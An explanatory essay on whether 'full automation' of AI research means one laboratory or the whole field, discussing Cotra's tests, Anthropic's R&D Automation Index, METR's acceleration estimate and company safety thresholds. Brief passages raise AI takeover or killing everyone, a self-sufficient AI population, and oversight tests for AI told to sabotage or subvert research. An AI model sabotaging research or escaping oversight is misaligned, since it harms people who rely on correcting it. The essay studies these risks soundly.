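# Fully automated AI research: one laboratory or the whole field?

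## What full automation means for one laboratory and for a whole field

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable. It includes finding better training methods, writing the code to implement them, preparing data, and running experiments to see whether a change helped. AI systems already do much of this work inside the companies that build them, and researchers and companies now discuss "full automation", the point at which the work goes on without people. They often don't specify whether they mean one laboratory or the whole field. A single laboratory might dismiss its researchers and carry on as before while thousands of people elsewhere kept writing papers and maintaining the software it relies on. Full automation of the field would mean that AI systems could still make progress if all human AI research stopped, which evidence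 from one automated laboratory doesn't necessarily show.

### The work and why its automation matters

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into four stages. First, researchers think of ideas and choose among them, such as the idea that a different mixture of training data might improve a model's arithmetic. Second, they design an experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting a dataset. Third, they run it on anywhere from one machine to very many, while staff watch for failures. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, divide much the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power, while research engineers write the code,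 fix the bugs and build the datasets.

Much of this effort goes into software progress, which means getting more capability from the same computing power through better algorithms, data and training methods. One simple measure, from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms reduced it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A fuller measure would account for some improvements helping large models more than small ones.

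Unlike automated bookkeeping, automated AI research produces systems that can themselves do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Software progress speeds up this loop the fastest because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

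The loop could still run slowly. Easy discoveries run out, experiments use up computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automation from acceleration. They roughly calculate that AI progress would begin to accelerate on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents is about 9% and think it has been rising. Both numbers rest on thin data, but the distinction is sound, because a lab could replace every human researcher with AI and go no faster than before.

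Researchers who write about full automation move between one company and the whole field, often without noting the change. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the automated workforce would be equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. They base this estimate on the computing power of a single developer. To show why it matters, they then ask how much AI progress would slow if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, without referring to a particular company. Toner and colleagues define full automation as a state in which AI systems drive the entire R&D process, but don't specify whether this applies to one company or the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an "AI–R&D system" as its unit, meaning the models used for research together with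 the processes that train, test and deploy their successors, which could describe one firm or several. Cunningham and colleagues state explicitly that the output term in their model can stand for either a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue.

### Three thought experiments

It helps to ask, each time, which people have stopped working.

**Lab automation** means that one laboratory keeps up its rate of progress without its own human researchers and engineers, while people outside it carry on working. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives this kind of definition on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she imagines the leading company firing its technical staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) also takes the company as its unit, but its end point is the moment when no human there directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. A company could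 reach that point and slow down badly, because the definition doesn't include speed.

A **closed-off lab** is an automated laboratory that receives no new research or software made by people outside it, even if those people are still working. It keeps whatever it had when it was closed off.

**Field automation** means that AI progress continues with no human research or engineering labour anywhere, including in universities, open-source projects and software vendors. In her post, Cotra also imagines all humans being prevented from doing AI research or engineering.

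| | Whose research labour stops | What new work still reaches a given lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab automation | That lab's own staff | Papers and software from people outside |
| Closed-off lab | That lab's own staff | None from people outside |
| Field automation | Every human researcher and engineer | Whatever AI systems elsewhere produce and share |

All three hold other things fixed, since AI progress also depends on chips, electric power, money and human-made data.

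Lab automation implies neither of the other two. An automated lab may depend partly on work from outsiders, so that it would falter if that work stopped arriving. The outsiders may also be human, so that the supply would end if people everywhere stopped working. Even if every laboratory in the world could dismiss its researchers without slowing down, provided that no other lab did the same, they might all depend on one numerical library maintained by a few dozen people at a university and a chip company. Testing the labs one at a time would never reveal this, because those people would keep working during every test. A test of field automation would require everyone to stop at once, so no number of single-lab results can establish it.

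If a closed-off lab can keep its pace with no human researchers inside and no new human work from outside, then AI progress would continue at that lab even if human researchers everywhere else stopped working. However, this guarantees progress only at that lab's pace and in the areas it pursues. If the lab lagged well behind the leaders, the field could still go on without people, but perhaps much more slowly, and other lines of research might end.

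A field can be fully automated even if no single lab in it could sustain progress alone. For example, one automated lab might be good at inventing training methods but poor at making them run efficiently, while another has the opposite strengths. Each would stall alone, but if they publish their results or sell them to each other, both can keep going, and the field advances without human researchers. A fully automated field could also include a lab that would suffer from losing its people because its own AI systems are weak at research, as long as stronger systems elsewhere keep the field advancing.

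### How outside work gets into a laboratory

The more a laboratory relies on the work of people it does not employ, the further its automation falls short of the closed-off case. Economists call it a spillover when one organisation produces a result that another can use without paying its full cost. Outside human work reaches an AI lab through four main channels.

Open-source frameworks are the most visible example of outside work that a lab relies on. These are libraries of ready-made code for building, training and running neural networks, such as PyTorch, that anyone may download and alter. A lab that uses one benefits whenever someone outside the lab fixes a bug in it.

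Researchers get ideas from published work. Toner and colleagues cite a small qualitative study of AI researchers and engineers that lists "studying other work" among the six kinds of task in their job, alongside designing and running experiments. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models improvements in algorithms and data as if they benefited every developer, but notes that this is a simplification, since a leading company may keep an innovation secret, or the innovation may work only with that company's own combination of models and hardware. A lab may thus use the field's published work while sharing little of its own, which matters for any claim that the field could rely on what automated labs share.

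Academic work and training are a separate channel for knowledge because universities supply people as well as papers. *The network advantage* (2026) examines AI patenting across Chinese regions and finds that spending on high-tech R&D does more for a region's specialisation in AI where its scientists publish jointly with scientists elsewhere. This evidence concerns regions and patents rather than frontier labs, but it is consistent with knowledge spreading through collaborators. Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites a 2014 estimate by Tambe and Hitt that firms which hire experienced IT workers from IT-intensive companies can gain productivity worth 20–30% of the returns those companies made on their own IT investment. An automated lab largely loses this route because it no longer hires researchers. It has also lost whatever its former staff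 never wrote down, and it can now get what new hires used to bring only as text or code, if at all.

Finally, vendor software comes from companies that sell products to the lab. The chief example is the code that lets programs run on a particular maker's chips, such as NVIDIA's CUDA. People who work on open-source software and people who work on vendor software constantly keep the two compatible, and a lab notices this work mainly when it stops. Compatibility can change with each release. PyTorch 1.9 and later versions do not support two older releases of CUDA, according to PyTorch's *Getting started* page for TorchServe, a tool for running finished PyTorch models.

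### Stock and flow

If these channels closed, the laboratory could still use existing code and papers, but it would lose the new work that outsiders keep adding.

MXNet is an example of software that still works but is no longer maintained. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects, retired this deep-learning framework in September 2023. The foundation's *Apache MXNet* page still links to the source code and downloads, so anyone can train a network with MXNet on machines and software from its own period. But the foundation's rules for retired projects, in *The Apache Attic*, exclude bug fixes and new releases, so the official version will never get security fixes or code to support new chips. Each year MXNet becomes a little less compatible with current hardware and software. TorchServe is in a similar position. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe* notice,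 existing releases remain available but no updates or security patches are planned. Its installation instructions list CUDA versions only up to 12.1.

A lab could prevent this decay. MXNet's licence lets anyone copy the code and continue it separately, and a lab with thousands of capable AI agents could assign some of them to maintain it, though they would then be unavailable for other work. A closed-off lab would have to maintain every outside tool it uses in this way, and also come up with the new ideas it would otherwise have taken from the literature. It passes only if it can do all this extra work without slowing down.

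The basic model of innovation in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which they take from the economist Charles Jones, makes the point more exact. Let A be the stock of software know-how, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and A′ the rate at which it grows. In the model A′ depends on research labour and on A itself. For a single laboratory, one can split the growth into two parts:

A′ = own findings + inflow from outside

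Lab automation removes human labour from the first term and does not change the inflow. In the closed-off lab, the inflow from people is zero. Under field automation, the inflow may continue, but AI systems at other organisations produce all of it.

The inflow also affects the lab's own findings. In the fuller version of the model, a higher A makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do better research. A training method published by a university group therefore improves an automated lab's next model, which will do the lab's research. If the lab missed the paper, it would lose a good method, as a human-staffed lab would, but its future researchers would also be somewhat weaker.

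Over a month, an automated lab that still draws on outside research would look nearly the same as one cut off from it, because the existing stock of research is fresh and little new work has had time to arrive. A large training run alone takes a few months, so one would probably have to follow a lab through several generations of models to see the effect of losing outside research.

If the lab speeds up, though, the inflow of outside research should be measured against the lab's own progress rather than calendar time. Suppose an automated lab works at ten times its old pace while people outside continue at theirs. In about five weeks it does what used to be a year's research, but it receives only five weeks' worth of outside papers and software releases. Relative to its progress, the inflow has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The lab is then most of the way to being closed off, even though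 nobody has restricted access. It will itself have to produce most of what outsiders used to supply, unless it turns out not to need it. The inflow would keep up only if outside organisations had also automated and were still willing to share their findings.

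## Ajeya Cotra's test: remove the technical staff of the leading company

Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines full automation by a test of one laboratory. She published the definition on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, in a list of predictions for the year. She would count AI R&D as fully automated, or nearly so, if the AI company in the lead on 31 December 2026 could fire every member of technical staff (the title several AI companies give to both researchers and engineers) and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She put the chance of this at 10%. If the staff had been fired in January, she thought, progress would "basically grind to a halt".

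The 25% loss is measured against the same company with both its staff and its AI systems at work, so a large speed-up from AI doesn't guarantee a small loss. Coding agents might double the pace of a lab whose staff choose every experiment, but the lab would still stop if the staff left. The speed-up is easier to estimate because nobody has to leave. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure doesn't measure how fast Anthropic would improve its AI without its researchers.

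A company could pass Cotra's test and still employ researchers. She pictures them setting broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, such as finding optimisation algorithms that learn from less data. For each goal, teams of thousands of AI agents would run dozens of experiments across hundreds of processors. The researchers would still be useful, but the company passes as long as their goal-setting accounts for less than a quarter of its pace.

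### Three stages on the way

Cotra calls the 25% threshold arbitrary because changing it would make the milestone more or less extreme, and nothing special happens at 25%. In a later 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she looks for points on the scale where something special does happen. She starts by observing that in every major sector of the economy, removing the people has always meant losing 100% of output, since tools such as ploughs and combine harvesters don't farm by themselves.

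Her first milestone, **adequacy**, comes when the loss first falls below 100%. Machines left alone would still do terribly, but they would produce something. Machines can contribute a lot when people operate them and still fall short of adequacy. Cotra guesses that farm yields would drop by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, yet farming is nowhere near adequacy, because without farmers the yield would be zero. The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

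A sector reaches **parity** when removing its AI systems would slow it more than removing all its people. Parity has no fixed percentage because it compares two losses. If farming would lose 90% of its output without machines, it would reach parity once machines working without people could bring in a little over a tenth of today's harvest. AI research at parity might therefore still slow sharply if it lost its people. Cotra places her 25% definition somewhat beyond this point.

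**Supremacy** comes when removing the people would raise output. Cotra's example is chess, where a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

She warns that a change of definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Once AI systems have reached parity, the choice of percentage seems to have a smaller effect. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI R&D by the end of 2028. He gives perhaps 26% for full automation, by which he means that firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. Cotra expects supremacy within about a year of parity. If she is right, the points at which removing the staff would slow progress by 25%, 10% and 5% would all fall within that year.

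### Two domains and their dates

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. This gives her six milestones. She picks these two domains because she expects them to set the pace for all the others.

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, and she wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. Parity would follow a couple of years later. By then, she argues, AI systems would be equivalent to millions of researchers, compared with thousands today, and the resulting acceleration would bring supremacy within another year.

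Production parity would come later. Cotra expects the AI systems that emerge from this process to learn physical skills, including mining and electrical engineering, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be deploying them in enough places and building enough robots. Greenblatt gives her median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. His own medians for roughly comparable milestones are early 2031 and late 2034.

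These dates are uncertain. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), her guess had risen to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

### From one company's staff to all researchers

Cotra opens the later post with her January definition, in which one company loses its technical staff. A few paragraphs later, she judges whether AI research has reached adequacy by imagining that all humans are "magically prevented from doing any AI research or engineering work" and that giant teams of AI agents replace them. She thinks the agents would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing very bad code might still push the research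 forward a little over years.

Cotra moves without comment between the January definition, which describes lab automation, and the adequacy test, which describes field automation. She then says that by 25% she had meant AI systems somewhat better than parity "in the AI R&D sector", which puts a figure for one company on a scale she had built for whole sectors. Her farming example shows how much the difference matters. If nobody anywhere may farm, the harvest is zero, but if only one farm loses its workers, other people still breed its seed and repair its tractors.

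The milestones may not be reached in order when one test applies to the leading lab and the other to the whole field. If both apply to the same sector, a loss under 25% implies a loss under 100%, so a sector that meets the 25% standard has already reached adequacy. But a leading lab could pass the 25% test while relying on a numerical library that only outsiders can maintain. If those outsiders also stopped work, the whole field might come to a halt, in which case it wouldn't have reached adequacy.

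Greenblatt's version of parity has the same ambiguity. He applies it to AI R&D at the leading company and defines the humans as everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research, which could mean everyone at the company or everyone in the world. The other side of his comparison returns AI to its 2020 level, and it also matters whether that happens only at the company or everywhere. If it happened only at the company, outsiders would still use modern tools to write the papers and libraries the company relies on. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, avoids some of this ambiguity by defining its Automated Coder milestone for one company, which reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI.

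### An invented example

These numbers are made up to show the effect of testing one lab rather than the whole field. Suppose a leading lab makes 100 units of progress a year. Its own staff account for 60 units, and papers, software and other work from outside account for 40. The lab fires its staff, and its AI agents produce 80% of what the staff did, or 48 units.

| What happens to people outside the lab | From the lab's agents | From outside | Total | Loss | Under 25%? |
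|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on working | 48 | 40 | 88 | 12% | Yes |
| They stop, and nothing replaces them | 48 | 0 | 48 | 52% | No |
| They stop, and AI systems do 80% of their work | 48 | 32 | 80 | 20% | Yes |

The lab's agents are equally good in all three rows. The row in which outsiders keep working matches Cotra's January definition. The row with no replacement is a closed-off lab whose agents do none of the work that used to come from outside. In the last row, human research has stopped everywhere, as in her adequacy test, and the loss is still under 25%. So field automation can be achievable, but it depends on how well AI systems can do the outsiders' work, which the lab test doesn't measure. In this example, AI systems must do more than 67.5% of that work for the total to stay above 75.

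The test is easier for a lab that relies more on outsiders. When the lab's staff supply 60 of the 100 units, it passes if its agents replace more than about 58% of the staff's work. If the staff supplied only 20 units and outsiders 80, the lab could fire everyone, use no AI and still pass, because it would lose just 20%. This is a good reason for Cotra to specify the leading company, which has less to copy than its followers do.

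Simple addition probably overstates the output of a lab that loses access to outside research. Cotra points out that people and machines depend on each other in farming, and the same may hold for inside and outside research. If the two contributions are multiplied instead (inside work raised to the power 0.6, times outside work raised to the power 0.4), the lab makes about 87 units while outsiders carry on and 80 when AI systems do 80% of everyone's work. With no outside work, it makes nothing. A real lab's output would fall to somewhere between zero and the 48 units that addition gives, and only gradually, as its stock of papers and code aged.

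### If every human died

In another post from January 2026, Cotra describes a further milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She gave it a 2.5% chance of existing by the end of 2026, compared with 10% for the 25% test.

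Self-sufficiency requires far more kinds of work. The AI systems would have to mine quartz, etch chips and keep the power grid running, all of which the lab test leaves to people. The research requirement is looser, though. Cotra expects that a self-sufficient population would quickly train better successors, but her definition doesn't require this or set a speed for research. The population would still need to do some research eventually, because it would run out of ways to fit more copies onto the same hardware and later run short of familiar materials and sources of power.

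Cotra prefers this milestone for thinking about the danger of AI systems killing everyone, because systems that did so before they could look after themselves would also destroy themselves. She also wants a target that people can't water down, as she thinks they have done with "artificial general intelligence".

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts her dates. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%, and his median is 50 years. Much of his case concerns robots, which he thinks will be slow to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. He also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge about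 particular machines exists only in people's heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

Lee's objection also applies to AI research, and it is stronger when more people disappear. If one lab loses its staff, people at rival labs and universities still know most of what the lost staff knew, and some of them will go on publishing it. If every researcher stops, any knowledge that nobody has written down or trained into a model is lost.

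### How much to rely on the test

A company could carry out the lab test by moving a research team to other work for a few months and seeing what happens to its projects. But nobody can order all the world's AI researchers to stop. Cotra also doubts that anyone will notice when the field reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it.

The test also fits the danger she worries about. In January she thought the most likely way to get AI that outperforms the best human experts in every domain by the end of 2026 was for AI R&D to be automated around the middle of the year, followed by a rapid intelligence explosion. If that happened, it would probably begin inside one company while everyone else kept working, so a forecast of when it might start can realistically assume that outsiders are still there.

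It becomes less realistic afterwards, because outside work shrinks relative to the progress of a lab that speeds up. If the agents in the invented example became ten times as productive while outsiders kept their old pace, the lab would make 520 units, compared with 880 if outside work also grew tenfold. Passing the test at the lab's old speed is therefore weak evidence about how far the lab could accelerate alone.

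The test is also vague about what counts as progress, since Cotra doesn't name the benchmarks, and the choice could decide the result. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that AI systems do much worse on the messy research work inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, a lab without researchers might keep raising its scores while it lost ground on problems that no benchmark covers.

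Cotra also does not specify what the fired staff do next. In reality many would join rivals or universities, and some would publish what they knew. Outside researchers would then contribute more just as the lab came to depend on them more, which would make the test easier to pass.

Cotra addresses a similar problem in her debate with Lee. She would like someone to count how many people AI systems need to survive and track the number as it falls, rather than ask only whether they could survive without any. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. For a laboratory, we could similarly measure how much outside research could stop before the laboratory failed the 25% test. The lab in the example makes 88 units after firing its staff and fails if it drops to 75, so it can lose just under a third of the work it gets from outside.

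## What Anthropic and OpenAI measure when they report automated research

Cotra's test is to remove a company's researchers and see what happens to its progress. Anthropic and OpenAI still employ their researchers, and the figures they published in 2026 measure how much of the work their AI systems do and how much faster the work goes, which are easier to observe. The share is nearly always of the company's own work, and the speedup is usually relative to its own earlier pace.

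### Code that Claude writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The 80% is a share of what Anthropic added to its own software that month. When Claude writes a program that calls a PyTorch function, the line with the call counts towards the total, but the PyTorch code that does the calculation doesn't.

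People still have to decide what to write and check the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the pace inside Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which holds that the time taken by the rest of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code takes five days of a ten-day project, instant code still leaves five days of work, so the project goes only twice as fast.

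The Next Web also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a share of a much broader total, which includes software of every kind, and it covers only one company's agent.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic tried to measure research as well as code in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026. It introduced a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages. The company's own models then rated the work on a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI.

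The scale has six levels, from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, an AI system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more worked solutions in the training data would improve a model's algebra. At both AL3 and AL4, she would choose the question and judge the answer. At AL3, she might also tell Claude to write the code that mixes the data, check the code herself, and then tell Claude which runs to start. At AL4, she would give Claude the question, and Claude would return results and a draft conclusion for her to check.

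Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people were still closely directing Claude on at least 64% of it. Anthropic says Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any subset of the measured work.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these numbers. Todd estimates that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research there might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would reach 100% in early 2028, so Todd's dates assume a somewhat steeper curve. Even at 100%, a person would still prompt and supervise every task. Getting from AL4 to AL5 means removing that person,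 and we can infer little from the rise so far about how long that will take.

The ratings are also open to doubt. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across laboratories. Work records could favour the AI, because an agent leaves a complete log while a conversation between two researchers may leave no record. If the bias stayed constant, it would distort the level of the index more than its rise. The result also depends on how one weights different kinds of work, since a ten-minute decision to drop a line of research may matter more than a week of coding.

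### Buying a tool or building it

The index covers Anthropic's own R&D, so it excludes the work behind the outside papers, frameworks and vendor tools that Anthropic uses. The company can therefore change its score by changing which work it does itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic does 100 units of R&D work a month and Claude leads 26 of them. Another 10 units go to an in-house experiment scheduler, which people maintain with Claude in a lesser role. If the company buys a scheduler from a vendor instead, those 10 units disappear from its records, and Claude leads 26 of 90 units, or 29%. If the company keeps its scheduler but stops renting some other product, and Claude leads the 20 units of work needed to replace it, Claude leads 46 of 120 units, or 38%.

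The score rises in both cases, and Claude's abilities don't change. But buying the scheduler makes the company more dependent on outsiders, while replacing the rented product makes it less dependent. A rising index therefore doesn't indicate whether Anthropic is getting closer to being able to run as a closed-off lab. The vendor may use AI heavily, but its work wouldn't appear in Anthropic's index.

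### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's claim is about which tasks its systems can do, not what share of the work they do. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". On Anthropic's scale, this work could be AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people direct it.

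*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. This figure leaves out failed tasks. If agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, with people stepping in on 33 of those, they have finished 27 alone. If they succeed at 90, with people stepping in on 50, they have finished 40 alone. People helped with about 55% of the successes in both cases, even though the second group of agents is much more capable.

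OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" (alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend). A model could meet this target by contributing findings as a good university group does, without being able to replace OpenAI's staff or the field's other researchers.

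### How much faster Anthropic is going

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks inside the company, compares the speed of Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier speed. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card (a technical report that accompanies a release) for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because METR included unreleased models.

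METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, which METR calls very uncertain. METR warns that its index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

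Forecasters often want to know the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than it would be with human researchers alone. METR's 1.9 isn't quite that number, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from Claude in the earlier period.

METR's measure also doesn't separate Anthropic's own research from what it takes from outside. The invented lab described earlier makes 60 units of progress a year itself and gets 40 from elsewhere. If its total rises 1.9-fold, to 190, while outside work stays at 40, the lab's own output has gone from 60 to 150, a 2.5-fold increase. If outsiders have also sped up 1.9-fold, perhaps because they use the same AI tools, the lab's own output has risen only 1.9-fold. METR's measure would be the same in both cases.

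Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

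People also disagree about how much individual productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, ten times the roughly fourfold gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if researchers really worked 40 times as fast, progress would much more than double. Its guess is that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough to double progress. If that is right, a true 12-fold gain should have produced more than METR's twofold acceleration, so staff are probably overestimating how much AI helps them.

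Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them, writing that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic is withholding findings that would speed up the rest of the field, so its own pace is a poor guide to everyone else's.

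### The thresholds in three safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. All three cover AI R&D but compare it with different things. The quoted words in the table come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* by Chan and colleagues, and the other rows paraphrase the 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

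| Framework and level | What the AI must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The historical pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High | Have an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
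| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | Fully automate AI R&D, with one sign being a new model generation in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | The pace of equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially | Historical rates of progress |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, automation | Do the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google's own research teams |

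Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its baseline of 2018 to 2024 must describe the whole field's progress, including contributions from academics and open-source developers. But it is unclear from the quoted words whose progress now has to double. If the threshold refers to Anthropic's models, the company could cross it without the rest of the field speeding up.

After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the company seems to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This is plausible, but METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own pace in 2024 and 2025, while the policy's comparison goes back to 2018. The answer also depends on whether an acceleration counts if AI caused only part of it. If AI use accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone brought the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section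 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report on where it stands against its policy.

A company could reach Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI's High level or Google DeepMind's acceleration level with all its researchers still working. OpenAI's High level doesn't require faster progress, since researchers with excellent assistants might still have to wait for computing power. Google DeepMind's automation level comes closer to requiring that AI replace people, but an AI system could replace any one team while the other teams kept supplying it with tools and ideas. Testing laboratories one at a time raises the same problem, since the other laboratories could still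 supply tools and ideas.

### Measures that could cover the whole field

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, most of which concern what happens inside a company. Some come from experiments: AI performance on AI R&D tasks, comparisons of AI systems with people and mixed teams, tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance. Staff surveys would cover productivity and AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Companies could also track how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The remaining metrics are the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how a company divides its computing power, the share of R&D spending that goes on compute, and a list of what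 AI systems may do without human approval.

Outsiders can run the experiments on AI R&D tasks. Of everything on the list, comparing AI-only teams with mixed teams comes closest to Cotra's test. If AI-only teams did as well on long and varied research tasks, that would be good evidence that people added little. Such an experiment is expensive, and even the AI-only team would normally start with the latest libraries, which people outside the experiment maintain.

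The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score could be measured for the whole industry as well as for one company. If the compute needed halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. An industry-wide figure would include gains from published methods and shared software, which Anthropic's index misses. But it wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had produced those gains, so a field that still depended heavily on human researchers could score as well as an automated one.

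Chan and colleagues also think third parties could estimate researcher numbers and compute use from public sources, such as LinkedIn and company spending. For more sensitive information, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest it could cover AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and the share of spending that goes to compute.

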